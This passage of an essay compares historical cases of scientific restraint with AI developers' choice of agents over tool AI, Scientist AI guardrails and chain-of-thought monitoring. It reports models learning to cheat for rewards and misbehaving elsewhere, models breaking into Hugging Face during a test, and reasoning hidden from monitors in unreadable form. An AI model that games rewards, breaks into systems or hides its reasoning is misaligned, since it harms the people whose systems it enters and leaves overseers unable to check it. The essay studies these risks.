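- They could not believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, or that the manuscripts would stay out of Germany.
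- A press release had wrongly announced that the Washington group had already seen the same neutrons in February, so the Americans seemed to be leaking.

The French also had doubts about who was asking. As far as they knew, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics community. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, adds that Szilard had only a three-month guest appointment at Columbia and was paying for his research with borrowed money. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

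The Columbia group held back its papers for about three weeks. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research into nuclear energy. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's case study of Szilard, concludes that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

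### The publication ban that followed

Secrecy returned in stages. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who would be giving up papers that could establish their reputations. The government offered nothing, and in April 1940 an admiral at a committee meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

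So Szilard approached scientists one at a time. He withheld his own reactor calculations and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. Turner had in effect described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, partly by hinting at an official effort to withhold papers, though that effort barely existed.

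In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper by two Berkeley physicists on the first step towards making plutonium. They had failed to see the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and their protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was already asking editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Under his plan, a committee of physicists would read each paper and either release it or circulate it privately. When a withheld paper was eventually published, its authors would get credit from the original date. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, well before the United States entered the war. German troops were overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure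 six months earlier.

The physicists had expected the secrecy to be temporary. Wellerstein told Grace that even the military planners thought most of it would end shortly after the war, yet the bomb secrets became permanent. He also thinks the failed 1939 campaign was Szilard's most important contribution in this story, because it got physicists thinking about security and led to the first serious system for reviewing their papers.

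### How much did the graphite secret matter?

The most famous argument for the secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. But when George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked, Fermi kept it secret. The following January Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption. The German project gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

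Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that keeping the secret mattered much less. They translated the German reports and simulated Bothe's experiment with modern software. Bothe reported an absorption of 9.2 millibarns (a unit of area) for his graphite, and the corrected figure is about 7.7. The error came mostly from a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and the Americans were using nearly the same value. Fermi's figure for pure carbon, 3.0, is very close to the modern one, but Park and colleagues think he got it by accident, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9.

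Germany's larger problem was the graphite itself. Bothe's sample from Siemens had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons extremely well. The corrected figures for Fermi's samples range from 1.4 to 3.4. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. The Americans had found unusually clean petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and could take over a manufacturer's production to turn it into graphite. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

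The Germans might therefore have learned sooner from Fermi's figure that their graphite was impure, but they would still have had no pure graphite to replace it with. According to MIRI, Grace's case study concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. Keeping the figure secret was a sensible precaution in 1940, but it probably did not change the outcome.

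### Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1978

In 1971 Berg's laboratory planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial genes. One possible next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, heard about the plan through one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. He also suggested using a microbe that does not live in people. Berg consulted other colleagues, and by the autumn he had postponed the *E. coli* part of the experiment.

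By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made it easy to splice together DNA from different species, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974. In a letter published that July, the group asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. The group asked researchers only to think carefully before a wider set of experiments, and promised an international meeting early the next year.

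Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, called the statement pompous after a misprint in *Nature* made it appear to ban his long-standing research. But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum, part of which argued for tighter restrictions. No laboratory is known to have defied the request. Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that compliance was universal, as does the National Library of Medicine in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

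That claim covers only the research that other scientists could see. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) reports that members of the Soviet delegation to the promised meeting were involved in it. Cobb does not accuse them of breaking the moratorium, but their Western colleagues had no way to check whether they had.

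The meeting brought about 150 scientists from 13 countries to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in February 1975. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the July letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, helped get the discussion moving with a session on "biological containment", which meant designing microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. One group of specialists had drafted a plan for a safer virus by the next morning.

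The following evening a panel of lawyers talked about negligence and liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over the scientists' rules. Fredrickson says this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. On the last morning they agreed to resume work under graded safeguards. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against.

The moratorium had lasted about seven months, but the rules that replaced it were more burdensome and stayed in place longer. A committee of the National Institutes of Health adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories the next day, and the rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. Some researchers had to argue for new security facilities before they could continue. Public fear also grew, and Congress and several towns drafted laws to control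 the research.

The feared dangers never appeared. According to Berg, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Grace's study of the conference, which MIRI's other *New report* (2015) summarises, found that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The study credits the conference with improving laboratory safety and says it plausibly averted regulation, but does not judge whether averting regulation was good. Biologists could test their fears gradually, in secure laboratories and with weakened microbes, and then loosen the rules, but this is not possible for a danger that only becomes apparent in a disaster.

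Money could easily have spoiled the agreement. A few weeks before the meeting, according to Cobb, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on one of the key techniques. If this had come out, the scientists writing their own rules would have looked as if they were trying to get rich. Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would settle newer disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells. In 1975 the scientists raised the alarm themselves and agreed on a plan before any entrenched opposition had formed, but the newer disputes involve economic interests and religious convictions that people will not easily give up.

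### Transmissible bird flu, 2012

The researchers who paused bird flu research had already done the experiments that caused the alarm. The H5N1 bird flu virus seldom infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin each altered a virus of this type so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. That December a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

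In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments of this kind. They defended the research in the announcement and said they needed the time to explain its benefits. During the pause, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, the advisory board reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers had appeared by June.

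The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers ended it in January 2013, except in countries where the government had not yet settled the conditions for resuming. No signatory is known to have broken it. The signatories gave up a year of follow-up work, but the pause did not reverse anything, and most of them seem to have thought throughout that the experiments were worth doing.

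After accidents with anthrax and flu samples at federal laboratories in 2014, the United States stopped paying for experiments likely to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It replaced the funding ban with case-by-case review in 2017, and an executive order suspended funding for dangerous work again in May 2025. Scientists still have no shared norm on such research. In February 2025, some 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the DNA conference. The organisers specifically raised research that gives viruses new abilities, but Cobb, who was there, says the participants hardly discussed it.

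### The gene-edited babies, 2018

By 2018 most prominent gene-editing researchers agreed that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet. The organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly approved. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. His team edited the CCR5 gene in embryos from couples in which the father had HIV, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Journalists reported the birth of twin girls in November 2018, just before the next summit opened in Hong Kong.

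Several respected scientists had known something of the plan. Jon Cohen's 2019 reconstruction of the affair in *Science* described a circle of confidants in China and the United States. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, took part in the project, but others objected. Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, heard about the plan in early 2018 and told He Jiankui forcefully that it was a mistake. Mark DeWitt of Berkeley also advised against it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email, replied that the project put the child's health at risk, and asked to be left out of it.

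These objections reached He Jiankui one at a time and in private, so he could weigh each against encouragement from elsewhere. None of the objectors had any authority over him. Porteus assumed that their conversation had dissuaded him. It was also unclear whom a worried foreign colleague should tell, and speaking out would have meant breaking a confidence. The norm was not absolute either, since a 2017 report from the US National Academies had set out strict conditions under which trials of embryo editing might one day be acceptable. He Jiankui treated this as support for his work, and he also expected to be famous for being first.

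Pollack's 1971 phone call to Berg was also a private objection, and it worked. But Berg responded by asking more people, who mostly shared the concern, and within a few years the whole field was discussing it in public. He Jiankui's critics never learned how many others had objected, so they could not object together.

A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Elsewhere the norm has mostly held. Cobb notes that editing of this kind is illegal in most countries and that a series of international summits, the latest in 2023, has opposed it. Still, in 2025 at least two American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing. Their founders say they want to establish that it is safe before starting any pregnancy, but investors now have a financial interest in what the research finds.

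### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so such a bacterium might meet little resistance when infecting people, animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacterial numbers down might not attack it either.

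Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but gave up the goal after discussing the risks with specialists in immunology and biosecurity. In December 2024 Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had also hoped to make mirror cells, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong evidence emerges that these organisms would be safe.

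Publishing the paper carried some risk, because anyone who wants a devastating microbe can learn from it what to aim for. But scientists had discussed mirror life in print for decades, and its authors thought that building it was at least ten years away even with a large effort. Withholding the paper would have hidden little from a determined attacker, and honest laboratories would have kept working towards the danger without knowing about it. On balance, publication looks like the right choice, though it would be harder to defend for something that a graduate student could make in a month.

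Researchers have given up little by abstaining so far. They can still make individual mirror molecules, which might become long-lasting drugs because the body struggles to break them down. It is harder to decide how close they should be allowed to get to making a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make those drugs much easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a living mirror bacterium.

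Mirror life was one of the main subjects at the 2025 Asilomar meeting. Cobb says that participants argued over whether to ban the research or manage it, who should decide, and how anyone would enforce the decision. They published 27 statements on biotechnology, including recommendations on mirror life, but each statement needed support from only about a tenth of participants. As of late 2026, the researchers have held back for two years, but their restraint has hardly been tested, because none of them was close to building a mirror bacterium when it began.

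### What the comparison can support

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers only six historical cases that seem somewhat similar to AI development, including the events of 1939 and 1975. According to the study, private efforts at restraint seem more likely when the risk is easy to see, the field is small and the government looks ready to step in. Support from journals, other gatekeepers and scientists with good credentials also seems to help. The five cases in this section mostly fit that list.

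| Case | Capable groups | Cost of abstaining | Clarity of the danger | Messenger's standing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | Two with the key result in early 1939, and more soon after | Credit for discoveries, and money for nuclear power | Disputed in 1939; much clearer once France was falling | Low for Szilard; higher for Breit's committee | Collapsed in about three weeks; a ban on publication succeeded in 1940 |
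| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small, fast-growing field whose leaders fitted into one meeting | Months of delay, then years of stricter rules | Plausible but unproven; later proved unfounded | High; Berg and his colleagues did this research themselves | No known breach for seven months, then work resumed with safeguards |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A few specialised laboratories | A year of follow-up work | Disputed, and the signatories defended the research | High; leading flu researchers | Pause held for a year, then work resumed |
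| Edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | The fame of being first | Widely accepted among experts | High, but critics objected privately | One team went ahead; the norm has mostly held since |
| Mirror life, 2024– | None yet | Low so far | Serious in theory, and impossible to test safely | High; some had worked towards mirror cells | No known defection, but hardly any test |

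Scientists held back when they had to give up only a limited amount of time, or a project that nobody could yet complete, but restraint failed when one group expected a large reward for being first. How much scientists must give up therefore seems to matter, but five cases are too few to separate its effect from those of the other differences between them. Berg, for example, had a better reputation than Szilard and also asked scientists to give up less, so nobody can tell from these two episodes which advantage mattered more.

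These famous cases also cannot be used to estimate how often persuasion works. A scientist who quietly drops an experiment after talking to a colleague usually leaves no record. Historians know about Pollack's telephone call because a public controversy followed it. Failed objections can go unrecorded too, and if He Jiankui had kept the twins secret, few people would ever have heard of Porteus's warning. Famous cases also become better stories as people retell them. Wellerstein told Grace that popular histories favour visionary individuals and leave out their mistakes, and the story of Bothe's error had a similar appeal.

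The Singularity Institute's plan had a related weakness, because it covered only scientists who had stopped. Learning that all of them had read a frightening report beforehand would mean little if their colleagues had read the same report and carried on. Finding out what changed Rotblat's mind would require comparing him with the physicists who knew what he knew but stayed on the Manhattan Project.

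The fission story contains one rough comparison of this kind. In the same few weeks of 1939, Fermi and Joliot-Curie were both asked to withhold much the same result, and both disliked secrecy on principle. Fermi agreed for a time, after long discussions with colleagues. Joliot-Curie published after receiving a vague letter and a few cables from across the Atlantic.

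## Why do developers choose designs they have been warned about?

The physicists of 1939 and the biologists of 1974 were asked to wait or to keep quiet. AI developers have more often been asked to build something different. The longest-running such request, made since at least 2012, is to build only tool AI, which leaves the acting to people. It tests the guess in *Publish AI Research Guidelines* that researchers will change direction more readily than they will quit. Most developers have done the opposite of what was asked.

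### Karnofsky's tools

The best-known version comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. One of his complaints was that the institute simply assumed an AGI would act by itself. A reader reposted this complaint for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

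Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings, and the program gains nothing by tricking anyone. He argued that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. A tool then explains that action and its likely effects to a person, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could write an AGI that stops at the explanation. He expected AGI to work this way by default, because nearly all software already did.

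The difference between a tool and an agent matters when the AI's calculation goes wrong. *Tools versus agents* imagines asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure every disease. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person reading a tool's list of plans would reject it.

Karnofsky knew that someone might build an agent anyway to beat rival teams. He thought such a programmer would already be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would be unlikely to take the time to apply a theory of safe AI. For that case he recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and expected little from raising awareness. He seems to have pictured one reckless programmer, but the companies that later built agents also employed safety researchers and issued their own warnings, which makes their choice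 harder to explain.

### Why tools turn into agents

Yudkowsky replied that telling an AI to make suggestions and do nothing else sounds like a design but doesn't specify one. A program that chooses among explanations still has to rank them by something, and the ranking can go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Checking the advice is also hard. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

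In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky said he did not mean "to completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents.

Another commenter there, a system administrator, described how tools become agents in ordinary work. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator made many errors while learning to do this without wrecking anything, and the results could still be surprising. Each step in this account just saves some tedious work, and nobody decides to take a large risk.

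Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition pushes developers the same way, partly because human review slows an AI down. Suppose a machine and its human reviewer each take five minutes over a task. If the machine's share falls to five seconds, the task still takes just over five minutes, while an agent without a reviewer would finish it about sixty times as fast. The speed advantage of removing the reviewer therefore grows as the AI gets faster.

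People who review an AI's choices may also stop improving them. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, including misclicks. People now mostly prepare the openings.

Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment to run next. It can also decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. That reasoning compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and real systems could fall short of both for a long time. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents, but expected the pressure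 to build them to remain.

### What developers built

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's expectation as a testable forecast. It looked fairly accurate for about a decade, because search engines, translation programs and the first version of ChatGPT all produced output for a person to read and use. Then companies began putting language models inside programs that let the models take actions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) dates the marketing of agents as the next big advance to the end of 2024.

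Mitchell and three colleagues work at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program prints the model's answer. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use, and then whether to take another step. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. Developers of lower-level systems can limit the damage by controlling which code the model can reach, but a model that writes its own code can open security holes that nobody foresaw. They examined 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, and found that many of the risks grow with autonomy. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people caught the error by comparing separate warning systems.

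The paper is a little unclear about which systems it opposes. Its main argument is against systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels leaves out the constraints, so a coding assistant that runs a short script in a sealed test folder already counts as fully autonomous. The paper also finds no clear benefit in full autonomy, even though it says that each step up makes a system more helpful because it needs less guidance. Developers would probably see that as the main reason to build such a system.

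Developers have kept building agents despite the warnings. In June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reported that OpenAI and Google were investing heavily in agents and hoped to create virtual employees for almost any job. TIME also reported progress that gives a sense of the temptation, with the best model solving 2 per cent of a set of real software problems at the start of 2024 and 71.7 per cent by December. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that Yoshua Bengio, who wants developers to change course, acknowledged that most leading labs were still betting on agents for quick profits and lower costs.

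By late 2026 the leading labs all sell agents, and programmers routinely hand them whole tasks. The share of AI use this makes up is less clear, since TIME and Infobae describe what the labs build and fund but give no count of users. During the July 2026 test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their warning.

### What the safer design is worth to a developer

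A developer who understands the warning can still have reasons to ignore it. A simple condition shows what those reasons depend on. The developer picks the safer design when

p × (own loss + w × others' loss) ≥ c

Here p is how much choosing the safer design lowers the probability of disaster, and c is the safety cost. The weight w is how much the developer cares about other people's losses, from 0 if the developer is purely selfish to 1 if they count a dollar lost by a stranger as much as a dollar they lose themselves.

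Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster would cost the developer $100 billion and everyone else $10 trillion, and that a safer design costs an extra $2 billion. If that design removes a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a purely selfish developer expects it to save 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. That is less than the extra cost, so the developer takes the risk. If the developer instead gives other people's losses 1 per cent of the weight it gives its own, it counts another $100 billion in losses, and the expected saving doubles to $2 billion. The developer then breaks even on the safer design, and any greater weight on others would make it the better choice.

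The choice is much harder if rivals would build the risky design anyway, because abstaining might then remove only a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. To justify abstaining, the developer would need to give others' losses a weight of 19 per cent. Its own $100 billion loss plus 19 per cent of others' $10 trillion loss comes to $2 trillion, and 0.1 per cent of that is $2 billion, the amount it would give up by abstaining.

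An outsider can try to change the developer's beliefs, their concern for others, or the cost of the safe design. The table starts from the selfish developer and shows how much each would have to change, with the other two held fixed, for that developer to choose the safe design.

| What changes (illustrative) | If abstaining removes a 1% chance of disaster | If abstaining removes only 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
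| Beliefs: the chance the developer thinks abstaining removes | Must rise to 2% | Must rise to 2% |
| Concern: the weight on others' losses | Must rise from 0 to 1% | Must rise from 0 to 19% |
| Safety cost | Must fall from $2 billion to $1 billion | Must fall from $2 billion to $100 million |

The condition leaves out that a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so beyond a certain point a bigger disaster adds nothing to its own loss. Laws that make developers pay for the damage they do would have much the same effect as raising w, because they turn some of others' losses into the developer's own. That effect stops once the company runs out of money. The safety cost could also be far above $2 billion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and a developer who thinks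 agents are the way to build it will give them up only for a very good reason.

The three quantities also affect each other. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people who gain from building agents are motivated to see the risks as small. If so, a high safety cost also lowers the developer's estimate of p, and a warning has to overcome both the cost and the lowered estimate.

### Which of the three has worked?

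Warnings about agents reached developers. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, quoted Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google. Looks had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". In 2023, as TIME notes, Sam Altman signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and his company later built agents.

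This doesn't prove that beliefs are unimportant. The p in the condition depends on how dangerous the design is and on how much of that danger one developer can remove by abstaining. Most warnings are about the danger. A lab leader can accept every word of them and still think that rivals would build the same agents a few months later. (Whether that is true is a question about holdouts.)

Outsiders find it difficult to judge a company's concern for others, because indifferent companies can publish the same statements as concerned ones. Such concern has certainly led individuals to change course. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said he should have seen the most serious risks earlier, and he has turned his research towards safety. But AI development continued without him, as the Manhattan Project did after Rotblat left.

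Cost explains the history best. Companies first stopped having people check decisions where waiting for them was expensive, as in high-speed trading, where Gwern notes that a firm with too many human checks could not compete. Human checks lasted longer where a mistake would hurt the company and checking added little expense. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues reported that technology companies were still holding back agents able to make purchases by themselves, for fear that one might drain a customer's bank account. Similarly, in the older cases of scientific restraint, scientists mostly held back when they had little to give up. This evidence is indirect, however, because although developers abandoned tools as tools became costly compared with agents, nobody has yet offered them a safer design that does the same work for nearly the same price.

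### Scientist AI

Bengio is trying to build a "Scientist AI", which would have a great deal of intelligence but as few goals and as little power to affect the world as possible. His 2025 paper with colleagues treats these three things as the components of agency. The Scientist AI would explain what it observes and give probabilities for its answers. Scientists could use it for research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Developers could probably be persuaded most easily to use it as a guardrail, because they wouldn't have to give up agents.

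It would be expensive to make. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He planned to demonstrate the method first, then persuade donors, governments or labs to pay for training at frontier scale.

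Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have since advanced the theory in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), which gives a formal argument for the part of the system that makes predictions. Their training would record most text as claims that somebody made, so that the system learns to explain what people say without taking it as fact or copying their goals. It would also never reward the system for what happens after it answers, so it would not directly push the system to steer events. To do serious harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions about the training, the training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does this.

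The proof does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues say what sorting facts from claims has to achieve, but do not give a finished method. They also accept that somebody could use the predictor as part of an agent. The 2025 paper describes a simple way to do this, which is to ask the system how to reach a goal, follow its answer, report what happened and ask again. Karnofsky's critics had said much the same about tools.

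LawZero has since attracted funding. In July it announced a gift of computing from the chip-maker NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026). Two months later Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which LawZero plans to spend on researchers, computing and a Berlin office (LawZero, 2026). Its published results are still mostly theoretical. In late November its research page listed one experiment, in which existing language models of up to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Bengio told CBS News that month that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because dangerous systems were arriving sooner than he had expected. It now wants to show that AI can be trained without teaching it to cheat and hide the cheating.

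So far, Scientist AI has not reduced what any developer gives up for safety. Gwern's argument about intelligence implies that it will never reduce this much, because a system that cannot act will learn less than one that can. Bengio and colleagues answer that a system can design good experiments from its predictions alone, and people can then carry them out. Nobody will know who is right until someone trains a large Scientist AI.

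### Were agents ever the riskier choice?

Perhaps developers ignored the advice because it was wrong. If a tool is no safer than an agent, then p is zero and developers have no reason to sacrifice anything to build a tool instead.

The best case for this view begins with people who follow a machine's long, complicated plan without understanding it, which gives the machine most of the power an agent would have. People who check a machine's work also get worse at it. Gwern points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that a pilot watching the autopilot makes a flight safer overall. Since a short loop can turn a tool into an agent, a world full of powerful tools would soon contain powerful agents too, perhaps built by less careful people.

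Today's agents also differ from the ones that worried people in 2012, which would pursue a single overriding goal without limit. A current agent is usually a language model that works on an assigned task and then stops. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already questioned the habit of picturing very capable AI as one goal-driven mind, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services. Developers can also learn from the small mistakes that limited agents make in public, which is roughly what Goertzel had hoped for from early AGI systems.

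Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat for a reward, partly support this view. Developers train agents largely by rewarding success, so a habit of cheating that spread into general bad behaviour would be a serious argument against this method. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained on tasks that rewarded cheating learned to seek apparent success, but the habit spread only to similar tasks. However, Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, and the UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced some of this.

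These points show that the tools proposed in 2012 were less safe than they sounded, and that a developer could reasonably doubt whether a "tool" was safe enough to justify its disadvantages. But the power to act may still add danger. Even Yudkowsky, the proposal's sharpest critic, allowed for some difference. The break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence of this danger, because a model that could only print text would have needed somebody to run its commands, and that person might have asked what they were for.

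## Can a norm keep developers away from one risky design?

Giving up agents would have meant giving up much of what the labs hoped to sell. A narrower request should have a better chance. Since 2025, researchers, many of them at the frontier labs, have asked developers to keep models' reasoning in writing that people can read, and to be wary of designs that hide it. At first, the labs had to give up little to comply. If a norm can keep developers away from any risky design, this looks like a favourable case.

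### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly every frontier model is a transformer, a neural network built from a stack of layers. Text goes in at the bottom, each layer processes it and passes the result up, and at the top the model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. Modern frontier models have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

A model's depth is the number of steps it can compute in a row before it has to produce a token. Hard problems need more steps than that, so the model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues from there. These notes make up the chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares them to the working that people jot down during a hard maths problem.

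Developers adopted chains of thought because they made models more capable, and the safety benefit was a bonus. Chains of thought are an incomplete record, since a model also computes things it never writes down, but they have proved useful. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said they had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

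A looped transformer needs to write down less of its reasoning. Before it produces a token, it sends the output of some layers back into the same layers, perhaps several times, a technique also called recurrent depth. This output is a long list of numbers, which researchers cannot yet read reliably. They call reasoning in this form "neuralese". If a model did all its reasoning this way, people could read only its answers and actions.

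### What the researchers asked for

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to preserve the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. The paper has 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and five at Anthropic. The rest came from Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute, universities and several safety organisations. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, endorsed the paper. But the authors wrote as individuals, so no lab had promised anything, and no author listed a Chinese company as an affiliation.

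They argued that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can usually understand what it writes there. They also listed ways in which this could stop being true:

- Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct results, however the model reached them. With enough of this training, the notes might drift away from ordinary language.
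- If developers reward or penalise the notes themselves, the model may learn to write notes that look good and say less about how it reached its answer.
- Similar pressure can reach the notes indirectly, for example when training rewards answers that look good, because the same network writes both.
- New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. Here they cited an academic paper on recurrent depth.

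Their requests were modest. They asked developers to find ways to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If a new architecture made monitoring impossible, developers "might consider whether to proceed", and should record the decision in the system card if they released the model. A developer might also reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model.

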